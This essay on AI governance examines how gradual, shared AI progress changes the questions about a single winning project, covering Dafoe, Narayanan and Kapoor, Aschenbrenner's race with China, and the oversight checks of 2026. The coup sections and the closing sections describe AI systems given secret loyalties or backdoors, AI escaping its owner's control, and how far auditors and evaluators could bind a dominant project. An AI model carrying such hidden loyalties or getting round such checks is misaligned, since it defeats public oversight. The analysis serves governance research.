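Every developer that considers itself the most responsible can justify trying to get ahead by arguing that it needs a lead in order to be careful, but their competing efforts would keep any lead short. Anthropic has tried to deal with this through separate commitments that apply when it can be confident that other developers are taking similar precautions. Those commitments require competitors to be able to check one another's safety work, without requiring any of them to be ahead.

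## Which questions lose their point when progress is gradual and shared

In March 2015 Brundage, then at Arizona State University, observed that many of Bostrom's proposals for collaboration depend on AI being easy to improve. One example in his comments, which *Superintelligence 28* reproduces, was a highly secretive international project, which makes less sense if building AI is "a long and incremental slog". Brundage accepted that AI might be easy to improve, but he thought people should recognise that the proposals depend on this and work out what to propose if it wasn't.

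In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, Brundage (2015) praised the book highly but wrote that it "hardly settles the issue" of whether one project could take over. He cited doubts from Hanson, Grace and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suspected that AI progress might stall as problems became exponentially more complex. Computers might then become as smart as people and have faster access to knowledge, but by then people might have that access too.

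Brundage found the governance chapters clear but rather abstract, with no explanation of, for example, how to get competing AI companies to invest in one another. He thought some of the book, especially its advice on how not to design an AI's goals, would be useful even if no dominant superintelligence ever arose. More democratic control of AI might also be worthwhile either way, because AI already affected billions of people.

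Progress is gradual if takeoff takes years or decades, and shared if several developers stay close to the front throughout. The two often go together, but some of the early questions matter only if progress is sudden, and others only if there is a single winner.

### Dafoe's three perspectives

In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2020) distinguished three ways of picturing advanced AI. In the superintelligence perspective, found in Bostrom's book, one or a few AI agents are far more capable than anyone else. Dafoe thought this perspective most useful for scenarios with a fast takeoff.

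In the "AI ecology" perspective, the world contains a large and varied population of AI systems, some like agents and others like services or companies. Drexler's collection of limited services is one version. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes another, in which copies of human minds push biological humans out of the economy, but no superintelligence takes over on a particular day.

The third perspective treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like steam power or electricity. Even fairly mundane AI could then lower wages relative to profits, make surveillance cheaper or shift military power. Dafoe considered this perspective closest to the views of most economists and policy analysts.

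The last two perspectives draw attention to what Dafoe calls structural risk, in which no particular person could have prevented the harm, as someone could have if an AI were misused or carelessly built. The harms of the combustion engine, for example, include urban sprawl, blitzkrieg and climate change. Similarly, better sensors and image analysis might help states find one another's nuclear missiles. That could make governments more afraid of a first strike and quicker to launch one, even if every engineer involved worked carefully.

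Dafoe thought people's perspective should affect where they direct their effort. Someone who expects a machine to gain a decisive strategic advantage soon has good reason to concentrate on the few groups most likely to build it, and to help them with their culture, organisation and safety expertise. From the other two perspectives, the total risk may be just as high, but the risk and the opportunities to reduce it are spread over many more scenarios, and existing governments and institutions matter more.

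The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a strong version of the general-purpose technology view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because turning a new method into products and getting organisations to use them takes much longer than inventing it. Electricity, for example, hardly affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings around production lines.

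AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits. AI does seem likely to spread slowly through hospitals and factories, as electricity did, but a company that uses AI for its own research doesn't have to wait for anyone else to reorganise. That company could go through a fast takeoff while AI spread slowly through the rest of the economy.

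### Values for a winner, and a share of the prize

Yudkowsky wanted the first superintelligence to act on humanity's extrapolated wishes because he expected that nobody could correct it afterwards. If progress is gradual and shared, no developer makes such an irreversible choice, so the question of which values to give the one AI that will run the world loses its point. A company gives its model some values, finds out what is wrong with them and changes them in the next version. Customers who dislike the result can use a competitor's model.

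Developers still have to give each system some values, and Brundage's point about the book's advice applies here. If developers use similar training methods, they might also all make the same mistake, and having several of them would then give little protection. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when so many computers ran the same software that one flaw exposed all of them.

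Asking how to divide a single windfall makes sense only if one company makes most of the money. Suppose AI companies together earn $5 trillion a year when world output is $100 trillion. Under the illustrative schedule in *The Windfall Clause*, a single company earning all of that profit would give away $809 billion. If ten companies earned $500 billion each, each would give away $4 billion, for a total of $40 billion. The public would receive far less from the same total profit because no company would reach the 20% bracket.

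Customers might also receive much of the benefit through lower prices, since competing companies can't charge as much as a monopolist. This benefit may not reach people who have lost their jobs. Dafoe expected that AI could make markets more oligopolistic, with a few companies dominating them, and increase inequality without any single winner. Sharing the gains therefore becomes a more familiar question of taxes, competition law and who owns shares. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend stronger social safety nets and suggest taxing AI companies to support journalism and the arts. A government can enforce these measures as long as no company has become more powerful than the government.

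### Isolating, seizing or influencing one project

The isolated international project needs a short final stage that a small group can complete in secret, and gradual progress removes that stage. If progress is also shared, the countries involved would have to stop everyone else from continuing, or outsiders might overtake them. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and that cheaper hardware and better algorithms keep lowering the cost. They think keeping powerful AI in a few hands would take unprecedented international coordination and increasingly draconian enforcement.

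The isolated project therefore loses its point, but international cooperation is still useful. Governments could agree on safety standards, share accident reports or inspect one another's largest data centres without putting all the researchers in one place. Brundage also thought "AI" was too broad a category for deciding what kind of cooperation to seek. Countries might want a common rule for autonomous weapons but not need one for translation software.

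The question of how to detect a secret project at the last minute makes sense if a small group might go from an unimpressive prototype to superintelligence before anyone noticed. If progress were gradual, there would be years of increasingly capable products, large chip purchases and rising electricity use, and governments would have no single last minute to watch for. Seizing the leading project would also achieve much less if several others were close behind.

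Some detection would still be necessary, because companies have models that outsiders can't test. But it would look more like bank supervision, in which regulators regularly check what banks own. Narayanan and Kapoor favour transparency requirements, compulsory reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers, all of which provide information about many companies over a long time. Governments would then have to decide how to supervise an industry, rather than when to take over a project.

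Influencing one laboratory's culture is valuable if that laboratory will build the decisive system. If five laboratories contribute equally to the risk, making one perfectly safe removes only a fifth of it. If most of the risk comes from the most reckless laboratory, improving the most careful one may achieve almost nothing. People who want to improve a laboratory's culture tend to be most welcome at the careful ones.

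Culture can still affect which companies survive. Narayanan and Kapoor compare four developers of self-driving cars. Waymo had a reputation for caution and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. Tesla was facing lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny. Four companies are a small sample, and car crashes are unusually easy to notice and to blame on the manufacturer. Still, the example suggests that a careful laboratory might influence the others by succeeding. Work on laboratory culture still has some value, but it has to reach several laboratories, and regulation has to deal with those that won't cooperate.

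### The finish line and the singleton

AI development is a race with a finish line only if the first developer to reach it gets something the others can never get. Grace wondered in *Superintelligence 28* whether the nuclear arms race was so intense partly because nuclear weapons were an unusually large jump in progress. If AI improves in many smaller steps, the competition is more like an ordinary market, where coming second is not a disaster. Developers would still be under pressure to neglect safety, because customers and investors reward speed.

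Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this kind of race is an old problem with known remedies. Companies neglected safety in American garment factories, meatpacking plants, steamboats and mines because other people bore the cost of accidents. The race to the bottom ended once regulation made the companies bear that cost. They think AI will need different rules in different industries, since rules that suit aviation may not suit insurance.

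Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish nuclear weapons from nuclear power. States raced to build weapons, but there was no comparable race to neglect safety at power stations, because the country with the unsafe reactor suffers most of the harm. A government that let hospitals use unreliable AI would similarly hurt mainly its own citizens. This is a good reason to doubt that countries will compete to have the weakest safety rules for ordinary products. It doesn't apply to weapons, and Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis.

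Regulation may come only after serious harm. New York, for example, reformed its factory fire laws after the Triangle fire of 1911 had killed 146 garment workers. Regulation by trial and error works only when accidents are small enough to learn from and their causes are clear enough to identify. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that it has worked badly for social media, where researchers still disagree about which harms the companies' algorithms cause. Cutting corners on safety therefore remains a problem even when no one can gain a decisive advantage by being first, although governments have more time to deal with it.

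Bostrom's original argument for a singleton as a cure for coordination failure began with many competing minds, none of them dominant, so it never depended on anyone winning a race. More competitors generally make agreement harder to reach, so shared progress makes the question of how to coordinate more important. It also removes one possible answer. Bostrom noted that if a singleton is the default outcome, a lack of cooperation beforehand might lead to a great deal of coordination afterwards, because the winner would impose it. If nobody is going to win, people have to build the coordination themselves, most likely one problem at a time.

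| Question | Premise it needs | Mainly undermined by | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which values should the winner's AI have? | One AI that nobody can later correct | Sharing | Lost; developers still choose values for each system |
| How should an isolated international project work? | A short final stage that a small group can complete in secret | Gradual progress | Lost; other forms of cooperation remain |
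| How can a state find and seize a secret project in time? | A sudden jump by a hidden leader | Gradual progress | Changed into supervision of an industry |
| How can people improve the leading laboratory's culture? | One laboratory that builds the decisive system | Sharing | Changed; several laboratories matter |
| How should the winner divide its windfall? | One company with most of the profits | Sharing | Changed into taxation, ownership and competition policy |
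| How can developers avoid a reckless race to the finish? | A prize that only the first can get | Both | Changed; the pressure to cut corners remains |
| Does the world need a singleton to coordinate? | Serious problems that separate actors can't solve | Neither | Kept, and more pressing |

If progress is gradual but concentrated, as in the surviving part of Kokotajlo's argument, many of the questions in the first column matter again. One company might lead for years and eventually leave the others behind. People would know which laboratory to influence and would have time to negotiate over its values and profits. Detecting secret projects would still matter much less, because everyone would know where the leader was.

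### Questions that become more important

AI systems that are each safe on their own can be unsafe in combination. In the Flash Crash of 2010, American share prices fell and recovered within minutes, and investigators thought that automated trading had played a part. Exchanges responded with new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. Testing each trading program separately might not have revealed the problem. The number of possible interactions also grows much faster than the number of systems, from 45 pairs among ten systems to nearly half a million among a thousand, not counting larger groups.

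Such systems also raise practical legal questions that a single dominant AI would not. One is who is liable when two companies' AI agents make a disastrous contract with each other. A court may also need to determine which person an agent was acting for, and a country may have to decide whether to hand over a rogue agent that has copied itself onto computers there. These questions can arise without a superintelligence, and people can start answering them with today's systems.

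*Value erosion* is Dafoe's term for the loss of things people care about because competitors do better without them. Dafoe observed that competition can erode any value that reduces competitive performance, just as a race can erode safety, and suggested privacy, relative equality and markets without monopolies as possible examples. Suppose companies that respect their customers' privacy grow 10% a year, while those that sell customers' data grow 12%. If the two groups start at the same size, the second will be about six times as large after a century, even if no company ever changes its policy. In practice, some companies in the first group would probably start selling data too.

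Dafoe traced the idea to Bostrom's 2004 paper on evolution, so it is older than most of the questions about a winner. Those who expected a singleton could hope that it would end such competition. With many developers, the competition continues, and AI might intensify it by making human beings less necessary. A government that needs workers and soldiers has some reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content, but it has less reason if AI does their work.

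The argument that competition erodes values can be taken too far, since competition has also made people richer and given them more choice. Many countries banned child labour even though it lowered employers' costs. Competition tends to erode a value when customers can't see it or won't pay for it, and when the people who care about it can't agree on a common rule. The useful research is therefore about particular values and markets, and how to make rules that companies can't avoid by moving abroad.

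Resilience is a society's ability to absorb a shock and continue to function. Narayanan and Kapoor base their policy on it rather than on nonproliferation, which tries to limit how many people have powerful AI. For example, a model can't easily detect whether a persuasive email it writes is for marketing or fraud, so they would rather improve email filters, browser protection and staff training, which work against fraudulent messages whoever wrote them. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that resilience matters for gradual and widespread harms as well as catastrophes.

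The Knight First Amendment Institute essay divides resilience policies into four groups:

- protecting institutions such as the free press and fair labour markets;
- building up research, technical expertise in government and international cooperation;
- taking precautions that help in any future, such as early warning systems and whistleblower protection;
- spreading AI and authority over it more widely, for instance through open models, competition and several regulators.

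Narayanan and Kapoor think the first three groups will help whatever happens to AI. They admit that the fourth might make a superintelligence harder to control, and recommend pursuing it cautiously while being ready to change course. Changing course may be difficult, because nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. The first three groups are therefore the safer choice for anyone unsure whether a single project could pull ahead. They make sense if progress is shared, and early warning would also help if that changed.

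Resilience is a poor defense against a decisive strategic advantage. A society can recover from a wave of fraud or a failed power grid and be better prepared next time, but it cannot do this if an attacker remains in control.

### Whether the unlikely case still deserves most of the effort

Someone could accept all these conclusions and still work mainly on the single-winner scenario, much as the commenter who objected to Brundage wanted to concentrate on cases with bad incentives. If one project would decide the whole future, influencing it even slightly might do more good than better regulating a competitive industry.

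Suppose there is a 10% chance of a single winner, and that a year of work on that case does 20 units of good if it happens. Suppose also that a year of work on ordinary competition does one unit of good if progress is shared. The expected value is then 0.1 × 20 = 2 for work on the single winner and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for work on competition. More generally, if the probability of a single winner is *p*, work on that case is better if it does more than (1 − *p*)/*p* times as much good when there is a single winner as work on competition does when progress is shared. That ratio is 9 at a 10% probability and 99 at 1%.

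This argument is reasonable, and the improbability of a single winner isn't enough to refute it. But the ratio of 20 needs justification, and high stakes alone don't give anyone much influence. For example, nobody has found a good way to enforce a promise against a project with a decisive strategic advantage, so a year spent writing such promises may achieve little even if the scenario comes true. Dafoe also thought the risk could be comparably high under the other perspectives, in which case the difference in stakes is smaller than assumed.

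The first few people to study a neglected problem usually each accomplish more than the hundredth. If each doubling of effort adds the same amount of good, then expected values of 2 for work on the single-winner scenario and 0.9 for work on shared progress imply that about 69% of the effort should go to the first and 31% to the second. An unlikely scenario could still get most of the attention, but not nearly all of it.

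Preparing for a single winner can also do harm if there isn't one. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting powerful AI to a few companies would concentrate the market, create single points of failure and keep useful tools from people defending against attacks. If the work in the example did 1.5 units of harm whenever progress was shared, its expected value would fall from 2 to 0.65 and it would no longer be the better choice. This objection is strong against licensing laws and bans on open models, but weak against research on constitution design, because that research restricts nobody.

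Narayanan and Kapoor reject the method of multiplying probabilities by stakes. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier journeys, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the deck, but AI takeover has neither past cases nor a precise model. Forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude, so the calculation can support almost any plan. For someone who puts the chance of a single winner at 50%, that case carries as much weight as the alternative if the stakes in both are equal. For someone who puts it at 0.1%, the stakes with a single winner must be 999 times as large.

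They prefer policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if their assumptions prove wrong, and they don't think a state should limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This approach is sensible for legislation, but it gives less guidance to a researcher deciding what to do next year, who has to judge which scenarios are likely even if he doesn't assign them probabilities.

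Dafoe recommended a broad portfolio, and his view of research makes a wrong guess less harmful. He estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from things other than the written answers, such as expertise, reputation and contacts. He expected any detailed plan for the international control of AI to fail if written many years in advance. But someone who has studied how companies bind themselves, or how inspectors verify a treaty, will probably be useful whether one developer wins or ten remain.

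### A fast explosion with many problems

Even people who expect an intelligence explosion may have focused too much on control of one project. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) criticises the "all or nothing" view that everything depends on alignment, meaning whether developers can make AI pursue the goals they intend. On that view, people either fail at alignment and lose power permanently, or succeed and let the AI solve their remaining problems.

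MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. The cost of running a model of given ability has been falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run models has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends let the number of AI researchers grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%. Laboratory experiments and drug trials would slow progress, but they still consider a century of progress in a decade more likely than not. The estimate depends on current trends continuing until AI matches the whole human research effort, and they might not.

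Political decisions would not speed up nearly as much as technological progress. If the twentieth century had run ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that a decision made within 24 hours would have been different and much riskier. Fast progress can leave many competing developers and governments with no time to agree, whereas gradual progress, even when shared, gives institutions time to adapt.

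Several of the resulting problems have little to do with which company is ahead. One is the moral status of digital minds. If some AI systems turn out to be conscious, people will have to decide whether those systems may own property, refuse work or vote. If every copy had a vote, the AI that copied itself fastest would win elections. Another problem is control of resources in space. A country or company that reached the solar system's resources first could dominate the others economically without attacking anyone, so MacAskill and Moorhouse want clear rules before those resources become accessible.

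Two rival states could give an AI system the power to enforce a treaty between them. This would help with many of the coordination problems that Bostrom wanted a singleton to solve, but the treaty might remain in force after both states had come to regret it. A world without a single winner could therefore still make permanent mistakes.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people can leave some of these problems to a well-aligned superintelligence. Others will arrive before it does, or have to be settled while the parties are still willing to compromise, such as an agreement to share power.

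If one project gained a decisive strategic advantage in an intelligence explosion, whoever controlled that project could also decide the rights of digital minds and the ownership of asteroids, so most of the other problems would become part of the problem of control. Laws and precedents from before the explosion might still influence the winner, but they couldn't bind it. If several projects went through the explosion together, each problem would need its own negotiation.

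MacAskill and Moorhouse want to keep the most advanced AI available to many parties, within and across countries, to prevent an extreme concentration of power. They also warn that competition during an intelligence explosion would reward whoever took the most shortcuts on safety. Wider access therefore helps prevent concentration of power but may encourage these shortcuts, unless the parties can agree on safety rules in the short time available.

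## The same premise applied to states and to small groups

By 2024, the winner in the best-known versions of the single-winner scenario was usually a country, which makes the premise more plausible in one respect. If the American government combined its leading companies, its nearest rival would be Chinese. Based on the average gap since 2023, that rival would be about seven months behind instead of seven weeks, even without any new discovery.

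### Aschenbrenner's race with China

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States must reach superintelligence before China does. He expected billions of automated scientists and engineers to make a century of military progress in less than a decade. Even without extraordinary inventions, he argued, a lead of a few decades would be decisive, as it was in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, about as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000.

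If military technology advances ten times faster than usual, a lead of two or three years would be worth as much as the coalition's. Kokotajlo made nearly the same conversion in 2019 and later corrected it, because followers speed up too. Aschenbrenner's argument avoids that problem only if most of the leader's discoveries stay secret. He demanded that American laboratories tighten their security drastically, since he thought China could easily steal their algorithms or even a finished model. Without secrecy, the lead of two or three years would probably shrink to months.

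Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence could overcome nuclear weapons too, for instance by sabotaging them with tiny drones, but Fearon's doubts about a disarming strike apply here as well.

The argument is more persuasive about safety. A country with a two-year lead could pause for six months during an intelligence explosion to make sure it could trust its systems, but a country with a two-month lead could not. With its average lead since 2023, the United States would have about one month left after such a pause. With the lead of four and a half to five months that American models have over Kimi K3, it would fall behind. So Aschenbrenner's standard implies that the United States doesn't yet have the lead it needs to race safely.

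He doubted that a treaty could replace the lead. Cold War arms control was stable, in his view, because each side kept thousands of weapons. If two states have 5,000 warheads each, a hundred secret ones change very little, but if nuclear weapons had been abolished, a hundred could be decisive. An agreement not to build superintelligence would resemble abolition, since a cheater might need only a few months.

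Aschenbrenner therefore wanted to offer China a deal once the United States was clearly going to win. China would accept rules on safety and proliferation in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee of noninterference. But China would have to trust a guarantee from a country it could no longer resist. It would also see this moment coming, and Aschenbrenner expected the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous" before anyone had an irreversible lead.

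### A coalition, and a Manhattan Project

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies, rather than a single actor, gains a clear but perhaps temporary lead in AI. The coalition would do this by securing its supply of chips, building quickly and delaying its adversaries' access to the same equipment. It would use AI to achieve military superiority, and would also offer the benefits of AI to any country that supports it. As more countries joined, the remaining opponents would become more isolated, until they preferred sharing the benefits to competing with a stronger enemy.

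Sharing the coalition's benefits from the start has an advantage over a deal at the end, because a country that hasn't joined can see whether the coalition keeps its promises. Amodei presented the strategy as his current best guess and said that it would require extraordinarily wise decisions. He saw no strong reason to think that AI would favour democracy by itself.

Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies permanently keep the advantage they had at the end of the Cold War. A coalition that could guarantee this would resemble the stable alliance of leading powers that Bostrom counted as a possible singleton. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) places both Aschenbrenner and Amodei under a "dominance doctrine" and cites Bostrom's definition of a singleton to describe where it leads. The physicist Max Tegmark wrote that Amodei's entente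 strategy was gaining support among American and allied officials and technologists.

The coalition might be less of a partnership than it sounds. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, so the other democracies would rely on the United States to keep sharing. They could contribute money, electricity and chipmaking equipment, and might insist on some control in return, but they would have to do so while the United States still needed them.

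The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the most direct proposal when its 2024 report recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The best argument for such a programme is probably that a government can protect secrets with its intelligence services, give one project first call on scarce equipment, and stop its own companies from racing one another. The need for more money is probably a weaker argument, because companies already spend more on cloud infrastructure than a programme would receive if it were given the Manhattan Project's share of GDP.

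### The trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about their own survival. They argue that these assumptions, which motivate the race to build superintelligence, also make the race extremely dangerous for any state that enters it.

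The first danger is war. A nuclear-armed rival would see a project that could cancel its deterrent as a threat to its existence, and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman find only three ways around this. The rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have no need to race them. The project might stay secret, but its buildings and electricity use would be hard to hide. Or the rivals might hold back because they expected to win, but that would take a race so close that nobody had time for safety. (Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage would keep everyone from trying.)

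If spies steal the model, the rival keeps up and the lead disappears. Better security can prevent the theft, but it gives the rival more reason to attack, so the danger remains.

A country that avoided war could still lose control of its AI. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but they argue that the racers' assumptions make it more likely. An AI that could defeat every foreign army could presumably defeat its owner's army too. If AI improved gradually, other states would have time to catch up or interfere, so an advantage is likely to be decisive only if it comes from a very fast jump. Such a jump would also give developers the least time to discover that their methods of control had stopped working.

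The last danger arises even if the country wins the race and its AI works as intended. The few people in control of the AI would then have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as well as over other countries, so a country that raced to save democracy from a foreign dictatorship might become a dictatorship itself.

This is a strong reply to anyone who holds all of the racers' assumptions. Someone who expects a smaller or slower advantage can reject it, but has much less reason to want a crash programme. Katzke and Futerman don't object to a country seeking a general lead in technology.

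Their positive argument, that states can safely cooperate, is less certain. They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state wants to race only if the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each would race whatever the other did. In their illustration, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it alone holds back. If *p* is the chance that the other state holds back, then holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better when

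10*p* > 1 + *p*, or *p* > 1/9

An 11% chance of the other side's cooperation would therefore be enough, which supports their claim that inspections could be far from perfect.

But these numbers make being left behind only slightly worse than racing. Katzke and Futerman assume elsewhere that a state regards being at an adversary's mercy as one of the worst possible outcomes. If being left behind is worth −10 and the other numbers stay the same, a state should hold back only when *p* is above about 58%. The case for cooperation therefore requires that racing be nearly as bad as being left behind, which may well be true, and that both governments believe this.

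Inspections might also be harder than Katzke and Futerman suggest. They accept that a treaty on AI in general is unlikely to work, because civilian and military AI look alike. They think a superintelligence project would be easier to recognise because it would need the largest data centres. However, companies also train commercial models in such data centres, and some say openly that they are aiming for superintelligence. By counting chips, an inspector could learn who was able to run such a project, but not who was running one.

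### Old questions about a national project

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list roughly 400 research questions for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit. They want governments to build the means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide, and they consider a US national AI project too dangerous to attempt. But they think the US government may well attempt one, so many of their questions are about how it would work. Quite a few of these are questions from early AI governance analysis, with a government as the main actor.

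| Early question | Question about a national project |
|---|---|
| How far ahead is the leader? | How can the United States measure its lead if rivals hide what their models can do? |
| Who controls the winning project? | Who should lead it, and how could it answer to the public? |
| What holds it to its commitments? | Could whistleblowers or outside verification do so? |
| How can a state take over a project? | How could the government bring in companies and foreign projects, and stop those that refuse? |
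| How does a lead become dominance? | Which capabilities would be decisive, and does the project need superintelligence to get them? |
| What happens after someone wins? | How little interference abroad would keep the world stable, and how could the winner avoid permanent authoritarian rule? |

The question of which capabilities would be decisive has changed the most. In Bostrom's account, a project became dominant because it had a superintelligence, which could work out whatever else the project needed. Barnett and Scher suggest that aiming for one specific strategic capability might be safer, because the AI could be less intelligent and easier to keep under control. One of their examples is AI that replaces ordinary workers and gives its owner a large economic advantage. In Sytsma's simulations, though, such an advantage usually took years to become extreme.

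They also list seven ways for the project to fail. Its lead might be too short, dangerous capabilities might spread to terrorists, or it might provoke a war. Progress might stall for lack of computing power or ideas. The AI might have the wrong goals. The project might get superintelligence and still not be able to dominate anyone, for instance because nuclear deterrence survived. Or someone might use the AI to seize power at home. Nobody knows the real odds, but if the project had an independent 90% chance of avoiding each failure, it would avoid all seven 48% of the time. At 80% each, it would do so 21% of the time.

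Barnett and Scher also ask how the project could recognise that its own strategy was too dangerous and change course. This might be especially hard for a government that had told its citizens that losing the race would mean losing their freedom.

### How a few people could take one country

The last of the seven failures can happen without a race. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined it in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for Forethought. They start from the premise that seizing power has always taken many people, any of whom may refuse. In August 1991, for example, the plotters against Mikhail Gorbachev included the Soviet defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, but their troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

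AI could remove the need for such people in several ways. The head of a state or company might replace officials, soldiers or engineers with AI systems that obey only that leader. Someone might also give an AI a secret loyalty, so that it appears to serve the public while working for a small group. If that AI then helped to build later systems, it could give them the same loyalty. Or a few people might have exclusive access to the most capable AI and use it to plan a coup, write propaganda and look for gaps in the constitution. Such access could help with an ordinary coup long before anyone had robot soldiers.

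Having fewer accomplices also makes a plot easier to hide. If each person involved has a 5% chance of exposing it, a plot stays secret about 8% of the time with fifty people and about 77% of the time with five.

People plotting a coup only have to overcome the police, courts and armed forces of one country, which some of them may already control, so they don't need a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. They don't have to disarm foreign nuclear powers, which can deter an invasion but have little reason to risk a war over who governs another country. Within a company, the chief executive may only need to become independent of the board and staff. Two countries with equally good AI could both suffer coups in the same year.

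Having many competing developers gives less protection against a coup than against world domination. Citizens might be able to download a comparable model four months after the leading one, but that would be too late to stop a coup that takes a week. A government might also buy all its military systems from one supplier, even if many others existed.

The danger depends on how much AI controls. As long as human soldiers carry most of the weapons, they can still refuse to fire. Amadori and colleagues describe "snap coups," in which an engineer or hacker plants a backdoor in a superintelligent system and uses the system to take over, but such a coup requires an AI that already has great power.

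Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers and governments to adopt rules against AI helping with coups, and to write them into government contracts and the documents that set out how a model should behave. They propose that independent teams check models, training data and code for secret loyalties, and that developers guard against tampering and against unauthorised use of models without safeguards. They also want developers to disclose what their systems can do and how they use their computing power, and to give several independent institutions access to the most capable models.

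Some of these proposals conflict with one another. Giving more institutions access makes it harder for one group to monopolise the AI, but also creates more places to steal it from. A rule that AI must obey the law works well when the law is clear, but in many coups both sides claim to be the lawful government. An AI that refused to help either side might let the one with more soldiers win, while an AI that chose between them would itself have considerable political power.

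### What the checks of 2026 could bind

AI developers accepted some new checks in September 2026. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) reports that Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

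A board committee can demand answers from managers and may be able to dismiss them. But when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, the decision didn't last, because the staff sided with him. If AI replaced most of the staff, the outcome of such a dispute might depend on whose instructions the AI followed. A committee that shared control of the AI would then be much stronger than one with only a legal right to be obeyed.

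An external auditor is less dependent on the managers but usually arrives after the fact. If the passage from crossover to superintelligence took three months, an annual inspection would have a one-in-four chance of falling within it. Embedded evaluators could watch continuously and would see models the company had never released. They might also notice an attempt to insert a secret loyalty, provided they could examine the training as well as the finished model. But they can only report what they see. Someone outside needs the authority to stop the project, and the White House accord gives nobody that authority.

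| Check | A project far ahead that still needs chips, electricity and courts | A project that no longer needs anyone's cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Work if the managers want them to | Same |
| Board committee | Can bind it if staff or systems obey the committee | Binds it only if the AI requires the committee's approval |
| External auditor | Can expose broken promises, perhaps too late | Doesn't bind it |
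| Embedded evaluators | Can bind it together with a government able to act on their warnings | Don't bind it |
| Rules built into the AI | Bind it if they work and nobody can remove them | Same |

A company could be a year ahead of its rivals and still belong in the middle column, because the police could enter its offices and the power company could cut off its electricity. Embedded evaluators seem the most useful of the new checks on such a company, especially if they have a legal right to report to the authorities. The company could expel them, but doing so would itself be a warning sign.

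Evaluators would be less useful against the authorities. If a president wanted to use the leading project to take over the country, evaluators who reported only to his administration would be warning him. They would also need to report to the legislature and the courts, which would need enough technical help of their own to understand the warning. Evaluators could also test whether the AI refused to help with a coup and required several people to approve an important order. They would have to do this while the project could still be forced to give them access.
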